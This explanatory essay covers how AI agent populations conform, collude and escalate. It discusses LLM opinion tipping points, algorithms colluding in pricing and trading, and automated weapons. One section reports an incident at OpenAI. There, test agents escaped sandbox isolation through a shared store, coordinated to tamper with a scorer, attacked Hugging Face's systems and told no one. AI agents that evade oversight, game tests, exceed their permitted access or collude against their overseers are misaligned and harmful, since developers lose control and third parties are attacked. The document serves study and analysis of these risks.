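De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, removed the memory and the points. In their groups of 50, one agent at a time saw a list of all the others' opinions and stated which of two opinions it supported. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from capitalism and socialism to cats and dogs. For almost all of them, one formula described how likely an agent was to choose the first opinion:

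P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

- m is the balance of opinion: the number of agents holding the first opinion minus the number holding the second, divided by the total. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the group is evenly split.
- P(m) is the probability that an agent shown the balance m chooses the first opinion.
- β is the strength of conformity. At β = 0 an agent ignores the majority and chooses at random.
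- h is the model's bias, which is positive if it favours the first opinion and negative if it favours the second.
- tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1.

With β = 2 and no bias, an agent chooses the first opinion 69 per cent of the time when 60 per cent of the group holds it (m = 0.2), and 92 per cent of the time when 80 per cent holds it (m = 0.6). In both cases, the agent is more likely to choose the majority opinion than the majority's share of the group, so the majority grows.

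It stops growing when the balance among new choices equals the existing balance. The balance among new choices is P(m) minus the probability of choosing the second opinion, or 2P(m) − 1, which gives the self-consistent equation:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

At β = 2 and h = 0, this equation has three solutions: 0, 0.96 and −0.96. The solution at 0, an even split, is unstable because any small majority grows. The other two are stable, with about 98 per cent of agents holding the same opinion. The starting balance largely decides which of these two the group reaches.

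Now suppose that the model favours the first opinion but nearly everyone holds the second. This opposed state can persist if the bias is weak. As h rises, the stable solution near −0.96 moves towards an unstable one until the two merge and vanish. At that point the two sides of the equation, drawn as curves against m, only just touch, so their slopes are equal. The left side has a slope of 1. The slope of tanh(x) is 1 − tanh²(x), and tanh equals m at a solution, so the right side has a slope of β(1 − m²). Therefore, with β = 2:

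β(1 − m²) = 1, so m = −√(1 − 1/β) = −0.707

Solving the self-consistent equation for h, where arctanh is the inverse of tanh, gives:

h = arctanh(m)/β − m = −0.441 + 0.707 = 0.266

The opposed state can therefore persist only if the bias is smaller than about 0.27 in either direction. A bias near this limit is still considerable, since an agent with h = 0.266 that sees an even split chooses its favoured opinion 74 per cent of the time. Yet at this limit about 85 per cent of the group holds the other opinion.

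De Marzo and colleagues found that with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs met the condition for an opposed state. The share was about 60 per cent with a small Gemini model and 30 per cent with GPT-5 mini. They then started groups with 95 per cent of agents holding the opinion the model disfavoured, and the formula correctly predicted which groups would keep that opinion and which would return to the favoured one. Larger models in a family generally conformed more strongly, and rewording the prompt could change whether a pair met the condition.

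They call the opposed state "misaligned", which suggests more harm than the experiment shows. The term means only that the group's position goes against the model's own bias. That does not matter when the choice is between cats and dogs, and on some political questions the bias may be the worse position.

### How many stubborn agents it takes

The same equation gives the tipping point. Suppose that β = 2 and h = 0, nearly all ordinary agents hold the second opinion, and someone adds stubborn agents that always support the first. Let z be the number of stubborn agents per ordinary agent, and m the balance among ordinary agents only. Each agent sees the balance of the whole group, M:

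M = (m + z)/(1 + z)

Ordinary agents respond to M, so m = tanh(2M). Replacing m gives (1 + z)M − z = tanh(2M). While the second opinion leads, M is negative, so write it as −y and rearrange:

z = [tanh(2y) − y]/(1 + y)

For each lead y, this gives the number of stubborn agents at which the group could stay in balance.

| Lead of the second opinion, y | Stubborn agents per 100 ordinary ones |
|---|---|
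| 0.96 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 6.8 |
| 0.60 | 14.6 |
| 0.38 | 18.9 |
| 0.20 | 15.0 |

As stubborn agents join, the lead shrinks from 0.96 to 0.38. With more than 18.9 stubborn agents per 100 ordinary ones, or about 16 per cent of the enlarged group, no value of y satisfies the equation, and the group moves to the first opinion. Just before the flip, 82 per cent of ordinary agents still hold the old opinion, so a supervisor watching for the loss of the majority would get no warning.

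If the stubborn agents then leave, the ordinary agents do not switch back. Nearly all of them now hold the first opinion, and 0.96 is a stable solution without outside pressure. Each agent that reconsiders sees a large majority for the first opinion and joins it. The group's state therefore depends on its past, even though no agent remembers anything. Physicists call this effect hysteresis. Reversing the flip would take a similar push in the other direction. In a finite group, chance could eventually reverse it too, but that may take a very long time.

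De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 Gemma agents choosing between gender self-identification and biological sex classification. The group changed its position and kept the new one after the stubborn agents were removed. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, where the model's bias was much stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect, and the group switched back once they were removed.

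Bias also makes flips easier in one direction than the other. At β = 2 and a bias of 0.2, the same calculation shows that it takes about 4 stubborn agents per 100 to tip the group towards the favoured opinion, and about 40 per 100 to tip it away from that opinion. This probably helps explain why the tipping points in the naming game varied so much.

### Who interacts with whom

In these experiments, any agent could meet or observe any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), Passaro, Flint and colleagues instead placed between 1,000 and 100,000 simulated agents on networks where most could interact only with a few neighbours. Running a language model for every choice would have cost too much, so they reused stored probabilities from Flint and colleagues' study. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent's memory has only 1,365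 possible states, and the stored data include the model's probability of choosing each word in each state.

The table gives the median tipping point across four models and eleven pairs of words, in populations of 10,000. The tipping point is the share of the population that had to be committed to the new choice for the population to flip.

| Position of the committed agents | Most uneven network | Nearly even network |
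|---|---|---|
| Hubs (the agents with the most neighbours) | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Agents with the fewest neighbours | 34.9% | 15.4% |

The differences largely disappear if committed agents are counted by how often they interact. On the most uneven network, the average agent has 8.6 neighbours, but the best-connected 2.5 per cent have about 55 each. If every link is equally likely to be used, those hubs fill about 16 per cent of all places in interactions (2.5 × 55/8.6). Randomly placed agents making up 16 per cent of the population fill the same share. The least-connected 35 per cent, with four or five neighbours each, fill 16 to 18 per cent. The outcome evidently depends on how often ordinary agents meet the minority. De Marzo and colleagues point out that a minority can also look larger than it is by posting more than others.

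Models varied widely around these medians. Between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn some of Llama's less favoured words. But in seven of the tests that gave committed agents the positions with the fewest neighbours, the convention flipped only when every agent was committed. When committed agents were placed at random, Phi-4 and GPT-4o were easier to flip on a network than in a fully mixed population. For Phi-4's favoured words, the median share of committed agents needed fell from 29 per cent in a fully mixed population to 13 per cent when each agent had four neighbours. Llama's favoured words were harder to overturn on a network.

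Some networks never reach full agreement, so there is no single convention to overturn. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran live Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on networks of 16 agents, each linked to three neighbours. Networks made of tight clusters often settled on several competing letters. Longer memory made these networks settle into this split sooner, but it slowed agreement in more open networks. Clusters might also keep a flip from spreading, although the experiment did not test that.

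### What carries over to deployed agents

These agents only had to match a partner or state an opinion. A purchasing agent, by contrast, costs its owner money if it follows others to a worse supplier, and it may have tools to check prices or records of past deliveries. The network study also used models that are now old (Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4), and De Marzo and colleagues turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum in the newer models they tested.

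Conformity is weaker when a question has a right answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched from their own answer to the peers' answer 13.3 per cent of the time on average, and 6.7 per cent when told to reason first. Conformity fell to 4.2 per cent when the prompt used arbitrary group labels, placing the model in "Group Blue" and its peers in "Group Green".

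A single dissenter can have much more influence if it gives reasons. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) paired seven models on three tasks, including detecting sarcasm, and showed each model a peer's opposite answer with an explanation. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 the largest possible shift, most pairs scored above 0.5. The size of the shift depended more on which model received the explanation than on which model gave it. Gemma 3 27B answered 99.95 per cent of the sarcasm questions consistently without a peer, yet it was the most easily swayed. Sometimes the peer's answer instead strengthened a model's preference for its first answer.

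The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their figures are not directly comparable, but both found large differences between models. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that yielded to a majority ranged from 8 per cent for one model to 90 per cent for another. A tipping point measured with one model is therefore a poor guide to the tipping point of another, and a group that mixes models must be tested separately.

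The remedy of making agents more stubborn would have a drawback. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measures how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong, and how often it accepts a correction when its peers are right. Methods that made models better at keeping right answers made them worse at accepting corrections, which is a real loss where agents are meant to catch one another's mistakes.

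Evidence from deployed agents is mixed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, hardly adapted to those they interacted with, so contact alone is evidently not enough for a shared choice to form. However, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI coordinated on joint projects in July 2026.

The experiments probably apply best to choices where agreement is useful and agents can see what others do. Suppose trading agents can accept either of two digital tokens as payment, and each accepts whichever one its partners usually take. Some agents committed to one token could then switch the whole group to it, and owners of the other token would find it hard to spend. No experiment has yet tested such a case with real money at stake.

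### Abrupt is not the same as fast

At a tipping point, a small change in the number of stubborn agents produces a large change in the outcome, but that change can be slow. In the worked example, the old majority survives with 18 stubborn agents per 100 but not with 20. Even with 20, the group takes about 21 rounds to reach an even split, where a round is the time it takes each ordinary agent to reconsider once on average. For about 14 of those rounds, between 75 and 90 per cent of ordinary agents still hold the old opinion. After the even split, the new opinion reaches 90 per cent in about three more rounds. With 40 stubborn agents per 100, the group reaches an even split in fewer than three rounds.

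As with the rounds of selling described earlier, the total time depends on how long each round lasts. Twenty-one rounds take 21 seconds if each agent reconsiders once a second, and three weeks if once a day.

The measured tipping point can also depend on how long researchers wait. For most of their models, Flint Ashery and colleagues counted a flip only if it happened within 30 rounds, whereas Passaro and colleagues allowed up to 100,000. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated simple rule-following agents whose committed minority could move around the network. In many of their set-ups, the minority always won if the simulation ran long enough, and it won sooner when its members moved more often.

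## When do agents coordinate on purpose?

In the naming game, an agent matches its partner because a match brings an immediate reward. Deliberate coordination is harder to sustain, because each agent has to keep to a joint plan even when leaving it would bring a larger reward in the short run. Agents can do this if they respond to one another's actions in a way that reduces an agent's later rewards if it leaves the plan now.

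Suppose two traders both know a share is worth $12 more than its current price. Each block of 1,000 shares that either buys raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| Blocks bought | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four each | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Three each | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| First buys 4.5, second buys 3 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

If each trader does the best it can given the other's order, both buy four blocks. They would earn more by buying three each, but then either could make an extra $2,250 by secretly buying 4.5. Suppose a similar chance to trade comes up every day, and after a breach both go back to buying four blocks. A trader that breaches gains $2,250 once and loses $2,000 on every later day. If a dollar tomorrow is worth d dollars today, the later losses add up to 2,000d/(1 − d), so the plan to buy three each holds as long as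 d is above about 0.53. The plan also makes the price less accurate, because the price rises by only $6 of the $12, compared with $8 when the traders compete.

### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple algorithms can learn a plan of this kind. In their simulated market, Q-learning algorithms set prices for competing sellers. The algorithms could not communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs too, and prices then gradually climbed back.

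Q-learning can produce this behaviour when its payoff estimates depend on the last round's prices. The algorithm can then learn to charge one price after a round in which everyone charged high prices, and a lower one after a round in which somebody undercut. The estimates work like a threat to punish undercutting, even though nobody programmed one.

Language models reach high prices without that long practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models in charge of pricing and found that prices quickly rose above competitive levels, partly because the models priced to avoid a price war. Small differences in the wording of the instructions also changed how high prices went, so a harmless-looking phrase could raise a firm's prices without anyone at the firm intending to collude.

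### Traders that hold back

Collusion is harder in a financial market than between shops, because traders cannot see their rivals' orders. They see only the price, which also moves when people trade for unrelated reasons. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) examines whether algorithms can collude anyway. In the set-up, as described in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), Q-learning algorithms play speculators who receive information about an asset's value. They trade alongside a market maker, long-term investors who ignore that information, and "noise traders", whose orders are unrelated to it. The researchers compared the algorithms' profits with those of speculators who each maximise immediate profit, and with those of a perfect cartel.

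The algorithms earned collusive profits when the market had little noise or a lot, but not in between. With little noise, they used a price-trigger strategy: each held back its orders, and if the price moved past a threshold, the others started to trade aggressively. In the example above, a breach raises the price by $7.50 instead of $6. The other trader can easily detect that if noise traders usually move the price by ten cents, but not if they usually move it by $5. Dou told Knowledge at Wharton that the penalties keep any algorithm from trading too aggressively relative to the others.

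When there was a lot of noise, the algorithms rarely traded aggressively again after a few unlucky losses, which is the hot-stove effect described earlier. Goldstein calls the low-noise result "artificial intelligence" and the high-noise result "artificial stupidity".

Dou and colleagues count both as collusion, but only the first is deliberate coordination in the sense used here. In the second, the algorithms share a bias and would limit their orders whatever the others did. A supervisor could tell the two apart by making one algorithm place larger orders and checking whether the rest retaliate. Both harm other investors, because the market becomes less liquid and prices reflect less of what the speculators know.

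### Exploiting investors who follow trends

Holding back makes prices less accurate but does not by itself cause a sudden shift. A second study by the same three researchers examines a more dangerous plan, in which speculators buy together to start a rise and then sell together to investors who have followed it. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) calls these followers positive-feedback investors.

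Suppose two speculators buy five blocks of shares each and push the price from $100 to $105, paying $102.50 a share on average. If they sold straight away, they would push the price back to $100 and make nothing. But trend followers see the rise and buy, which takes the price to $112. The speculators then sell their ten blocks as the price falls to $107. They receive $109.50 a share on average, a profit of $7, and the trend followers still hold shares they bought near the top.

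Dou identifies two obstacles to this plan. Once the bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell first. In the example, the first to sell makes $8.25 a share and the second only $5.75. The other obstacle is that if a speculator leaves the plan so early that no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing it.

In simulation, algorithms with a planning module, which estimates how today's trades will affect later opportunities, overcame both obstacles. They used rules that combine several price triggers and did not communicate. When trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies of buying and selling together to create bubbles and then profit from their collapse. The simpler Q-learning algorithms, which only react to past results, did not do this, so the more capable algorithms made this market less stable.

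### From simulation to real markets

Goldstein considers such experiments credible because an algorithm, unlike a human volunteer, does not know whether it is in a laboratory. That answers only part of the objection. The algorithm may well behave the same way in a real market, but that market has more participants, changing rules and rivals missing from the simulation.

Training time is one obstacle to learned coordination. The Q-learning investors in the mutual-fund experiment trained for 500,000 rounds, which would take about five years for an agent that traded once a minute during US market hours. A firm would more likely train its agent in a simulator and then release it among rivals it has not trained against. A threat that deterred its training partners may have no effect on these rivals. This obstacle is smaller for language models, which raised prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments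 without any training against each other.

The results also depend on design. Collusion disappeared at moderate noise levels, and only planning algorithms produced bubbles. Q-learning and language-model investors also behaved differently from each other in the fund that Anand and colleagues simulated. A result for one kind of agent may therefore not hold for another, and nobody has yet shown that language models would sustain a trading plan as readily as they sustain a high price.

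These results are hard to check in real markets because researchers do not know which participants use which algorithms. Authorities have traditionally looked for evidence that traders communicated or intended to collude, but the algorithms in these simulations would leave no evidence of either. Goldstein suggests regulators may have to change that approach.

The simulations give some support to Jonathan Hall's November 2026 warning about collusion, volatility and liquidity, as reported by Jakubowski. The colluding algorithms reduced liquidity, and the planning algorithms made prices more volatile. But the simulations are not evidence that agents trading real money already do this.

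### How agents at OpenAI began to work together

Unlike the simulated traders, which never exchanged messages, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026. They worked together to tamper with the scorer of a test they were taking, and about 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, using the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They belong to two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, and took no payment from OpenAI.

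The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, each in its own sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents. But the sandboxes all got software from one internal store, and agents discovered they could leave notes there.

The first notes predate the July test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run in May needed a file it could not reach, reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a request in the store. Other agents found the note and added their own.

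| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 to 13 May | Agents in training begin leaving one another notes |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff trace an alert to agents using the store as a message board, and let the test continue |
| 4 to 6 July | Heavy agent traffic makes the store unavailable; OpenAI replaces it with an empty one |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent starts the main message board |
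| Three hours later | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 9 July, morning | A second agent takes over much of the coordination |
| 11 July, 04:40 | An agent finds a way to extract data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, afternoon | Hundreds of agents are taking part in the attack |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, including the attack's main coordinators |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
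| 19 to 20 July | OpenAI receives an alert and connects its agents with the attack |

The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Many other agents were in the same position. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part, because they had more time to search their surroundings.

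Training also contributed. OpenAI teaches its models to work with other agents through an official tool. It believes they generalised from this to improvised channels, and that training then rewarded some of the results. This may explain why agents were using the store to communicate again two days after it was replaced on 6 July, even though the new store contained none of the old notes.

### Joint work and sacrifice

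Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They could have submitted those answers for full marks, but they had read the paper describing the test and inferred that the scorer would also check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI used no such check. The agents shared this false belief and did not correct it by talking to one another, and it led to days of joint work, including most of the attack.

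The agents divided up the work. While it was active, the second coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board, and Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents reserved shared resources by posting "HOLD" and could block one another's proposals with "VETO". In one case, an agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed this as improper, and the first agent complied. But the system often worked badly. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step and went ahead when none came.

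Several agents risked failing their own task, or ended their run early, to learn how the scorer worked, though only the agents that remained could use that information. This goes beyond the trading example, where fear of punishment keeps each trader in the plan. The agents on the board pressured volunteers but had no comparable penalty for refusing. Their reasoning often mentioned helping "peers" or the "collective".

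Some of these sacrifices were small, however. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budget, and many volunteers thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. The agent that first suggested one type of experiment prepared to run it on itself, then cancelled minutes before submitting its work because it judged the risk to its score too high.

The sharpest shift came on 11 July. After one agent extracted data from Hugging Face and another reproduced the result, the proportion of the board's active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within hours. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Almost all (97) wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were following an assignment or a division of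 labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. (An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.)

A common cause and direct influence worked alongside the deliberate plan. Most of these agents apparently had their own reason to join once they knew the attack was possible, and they all learned this from the board at about the same time. They were also influenced by each other's example. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one dismissed the problem with the words "task impossible, peers doing it".

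### Who noticed

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. The company then used other AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It still did not know which model was behind the attack or who was running it.

OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. An internal team observed message-board activity in late May, and on 27 June the staff on duty knew that agents in an ExploitGym test were using the store to communicate. After the outage in July, responders closed the security gaps they had found, and testing resumed. OpenAI says that the leaders of its incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, almost eleven days after the main board began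 and six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. It concerned later agent activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

None of the agents told a person. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it.

Stopping the agents did not end the coordination either, because their messages remained in the store. A later group found the board after 13 July and adopted the message-signing method that the first group had devised to prevent impersonation. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained control of the store using material that earlier agents had left behind. Agents can evidently carry on a joint project without running at the same time.

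OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In preliminary tests after the incident, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. However, OpenAI has an interest in presenting its products as safer than its research models, and even a low rate per agent can produce incidents when many agents are running.

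The independent account has weaknesses too. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential details from what they published. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. The scale of the coordination is more certain than the agents' motives, because the messages survive.

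### Whose plan was it?

Agents can appear to coordinate when their owners are directing them. If one person runs a hundred accounts and tells them all to promote the same cause, the result may look like a movement among agents, but it reflects one person's decision. This makes activity on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, harder to interpret. Passaro and colleagues note that hundreds of thousands of agents there have formed communities in which interaction is highly hierarchical. Such a hierarchy can arise without a joint plan, since a few accounts may attract most of the replies because they post more often or because their owners want attention.

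The earlier finding that Moltbook's agents hardly adapted to those they interacted with is another reason to doubt that they coordinated on purpose, since agents following a joint plan should respond to one another. But an observer cannot tell from posts alone whether the agents or their owners decided what to say. That would also require the owners' instructions and, ideally, a comparison between agents told what to say and agents left to choose for themselves.

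The OpenAI case is much clearer because investigators had that kind of evidence. The instructions told each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart, but the transcripts show that they found one another. No person ordered the joint project, although OpenAI's training had made collaboration more likely. On Moltbook, the same number of messages would have been much weaker evidence, because an owner might have instructed an agent to send any of them.

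## Could automated forces escalate a conflict before commanders can intervene?

A country can enter or widen a war without any leader deciding to. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In accidental escalation, a state does something it never meant to do, because equipment fails, a person makes a mistake or commanders lack full control of their forces. For example, a software fault might make a missile battery fire. In inadvertent escalation, the state means to act but does not know that the act crosses a line its rival cares about, as when an admiral sends a patrol through waters that the rival privately treats as off limits.

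Automated weapons blur the distinction between deliberate and accidental escalation. Suppose a ship's defences follow their rules correctly and shoot down an unarmed drone that came too close. Officers chose the rules, but nobody decided to fire that shot or considered how the drone's owner would interpret it that day. If the owner's forces also respond by rule, each side's response can trigger the other's in a feedback loop. The feared result is a flash war, a hypothetical conflict in which interacting automated forces escalate faster than people can stop them.

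### Why two defences might attack each other

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a force that waits for a person's approval may lose to a faster one that does not. Each side therefore has a reason to remove approvals, even if it distrusts its own machines, because it expects the other side to do the same. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States should respond to rivals whose machines decided badly but faster.

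*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a scenario that could arise in a political crisis, when two states deploy swarms of armed drones close to each other. The control software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, and a swarm that waits may lose its drones before they can fire. The software on one side mistakes the glint of the sun for a rocket flame and counter-attacks. The other side's software detects this real attack and responds to it. Better sensors would not stop the exchange once it had begun, because only the original signal was false.

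Neither side can test in advance how its automated forces would interact with the other's, because it would need the other's software. Altmann and Sauer compare this interaction to a 2011 case on Amazon, in which two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and, within weeks, raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. Nobody bought the book at that price, and one of the sellers eventually noticed the increase.

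### One encounter, second by second

Suppose two states, Red and Blue, each keep a swarm of drones over a disputed strait, with the swarms 10 kilometres apart. Each swarm carries 60 missiles that fly at one kilometre a second, and it answers every launch it detects with three of its own. These numbers are invented, but the delays fit Altmann and Sauer's account, in which machines react within a split second, messages to and from commanders take up to a few seconds, and people need a few minutes to think.

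| Time | Event | Missiles launched so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Sunlight flashes off a Red drone; Blue's software classifies it as a launch | 0 |
| 0.4 seconds | Blue fires 3 missiles | 3 |
| 0.8 seconds | Red fires 9 | 12 |
| 1.2 seconds | Blue fires 27 | 39 |
| 1.6 seconds | Red fires its remaining 51 | 90 |
| 2.0 seconds | Blue fires its remaining 30 | 120 |
| 3 seconds | Alerts reach both headquarters | 120 |
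| About 10 seconds | The first missiles hit | 120 |
| About 4 minutes | Commanders have a first account of what happened | 120 |

Nobody can intervene in the first two seconds. In the seven seconds between the alert and the first hit, an officer could order the missiles to abort, if they can receive such an order. But the officer's screen shows real enemy missiles approaching, and there is too little time to discover that the exchange began with a reflection. If only one side's officer aborts, that also spares the enemy's drones without saving any of the officer's own.

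People have far more influence before the encounter, when they write the rule. If each swarm answered a launch with one missile instead of three, only seven missiles would be in the air when the alerts arrived, and the swarms would take 48 seconds to run out of missiles. An officer would still have little time, but could hold back most of the missiles. If the rule required each swarm to take evasive action and hold fire until something hit it, the flash of sunlight would not trigger any launches. However, a swarm following this rule would suffer more damage in a real attack.

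Commanders have another opportunity to intervene after the exchange, when both swarms are empty. Suppose Blue also has a missile battery 300 kilometres away. If a person must approve its launch, the automated exchange ends at the strait, and any further fighting is a human decision. If Blue has programmed the battery to retaliate for the loss of the swarm, the exchange continues automatically. The size of a flash war therefore depends on how many levels of force respond automatically to the level below.

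### How far the market comparison holds

Scharre (Foreign Policy, 2018) compares a flash war to a flash crash and points out that markets have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, while battlefields have none. The comparison is sound on the central mechanism, a fast feedback loop between programs that each work as their owners intended.

Secrecy is a bigger problem in war than in markets. Trading firms hide their programs, but they all see the same prices, and investigators can examine their trades after a crash. Rival forces hide their losses and sensor data as well as their programs, and they deliberately send each other false signals. In the example, Red might never learn about the reflection, and if Blue explained it, Red would have good reason to doubt the explanation.

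Market losses are easier to reverse than military ones. Exchanges can cancel trades, as they did after the 2010 crash, but no authority can undo a missile strike. Bargain hunters can also slow a market's fall because they expect to profit from buying at low prices, whereas nobody has a similar incentive to intervene between two fighting swarms.

Altmann and Sauer place most weight on the lack of a common authority. An exchange can halt all trading at once, but no institution can make two hostile states stop fighting. A state does have one advantage over a market, because its commanders can order all of its own forces to stop, while a trading firm cannot give orders to its competitors. But stopping alone is dangerous while the other side keeps firing.

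The physical limits of war weaken the argument more. A trading program can place another order using almost no resources, but a swarm with no missiles left has to return to base, and moving an army takes days or weeks. For fighting to spread across a region within minutes, both sides would need large numbers of loaded weapons within range of each other and authorised to fire without human approval.

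Missile flight time gives people less chance to intervene than one might expect, because software can keep firing before anything lands. In the worked encounter, the software reacted to launches rather than hits, so all 120 missiles were in the air eight seconds before the first one landed. A five-minute flight delays the damage by five minutes, but it doesn't delay the decision to fire. The delay protects people only if they can recall a weapon or if the next launch has to wait for them.

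A battle that lasts seconds is therefore plausible, but a whole war at that speed is not, at least with weapons like these.

### A fast start to a slower war

A brief exchange between automated forces could cause a long war if it convinced leaders that war had already begun. They would make the later decisions themselves, under pressure and with poor information.

Escalation could start with a cyberattack, because cyberattacks have no flight time and do not run out like missiles. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. Suppose Blue's automated defence traces an intrusion to a Red network and disables that network, which also carries data from Red's early-warning radars. In the middle of a crisis, Red's leaders would lose their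 ability to see incoming missiles. They could not tell whether a program had responded automatically or Blue was preparing to strike.

Early-warning systems can also start a crisis by themselves. Ballistic missiles arrive 10 to 30 minutes after launch, so a state that fears losing its own missiles on the ground has a reason to fire before they land. In September 1983, a Soviet system indicated to Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov knew that the warning satellites were new and thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles. Ground radars detected nothing. Although he thought the chance that the attack was real was about even, he correctly reported a malfunction.

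Scharre argues that an automated system would have done whatever its programmers told it to do. That was true of systems in 1983. A modern language model could also reason that five missiles make no sense as a first strike, but it might do so only for some versions of the question.

The way the system presented its data made Petrov's decision harder. Horowitz and colleagues note that its sensors had measured a flash, but the system reported a launch and a missile strike. A display that reported only the flash would have made it clearer that the rest was inference, but Petrov would have had to interpret the flash himself, which takes time.

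Human judgement is not always a safeguard. Around the same period, the Soviet KGB developed a program called VRYAN to warn leaders when they would need to strike first. Soviet leaders suspected that the United States wanted the ability to win a nuclear war, and intelligence officers tended to submit data that fitted this suspicion, so the program's results seemed to confirm it. People were involved at every step, and the process did not depend on speed. Horowitz and colleagues describe it as a feedback loop that intensified the leaders' fears, which peaked during a NATO exercise in November 1983.

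### How much armed forces have automated

Navies and armies have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s. The crew of a US warship can switch on a mode in which the system detects incoming missiles and fires at them without further approval. Forces have seldom used these modes in combat, according to Scharre. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries were involved in several friendly-fire incidents. These were automated errors, but there was no opposing automated force to respond, so they did not start a cycle of automated responses.

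Most such defences carry little risk of a flash war because they shoot at missiles and shells already in flight, so the attacker loses only what it has already fired. The risk is greater if a defence fires at the launcher, because the attacker then loses equipment and perhaps people, and its own defences may respond. Altmann and Sauer noted in 2017 that some advanced systems could already target the source of incoming fire automatically.

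The war in Ukraine is not a test of the flash-war argument. Scharre put the number of drones on the front lines in the tens of thousands and said that people controlled most of them remotely. If a person steers each drone, the exchange can go no faster than that person reacts. The drones also did not work together as swarms, and a battle between 10,000 separate drones is very different from one between swarms that share information and attack together.

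In October 2016 the US Department of Defense released 103 small drones that adjusted their formation and made decisions collectively. But that demonstration had no enemy swarm, and the danger comes from how two swarms would interact. Scharre expects it will be several decades before armies fight at machine speed along a whole front. He thinks armies change slowly in peacetime because they do not know what works until they fight.

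No flash war is on record. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues knew of no accidental war of any kind, although accidents had often raised tensions between states. This record is only weak evidence that flash wars will not happen, because large automated forces with permission to attack each other have not yet met in a crisis.

### What a wargame with automated forces found

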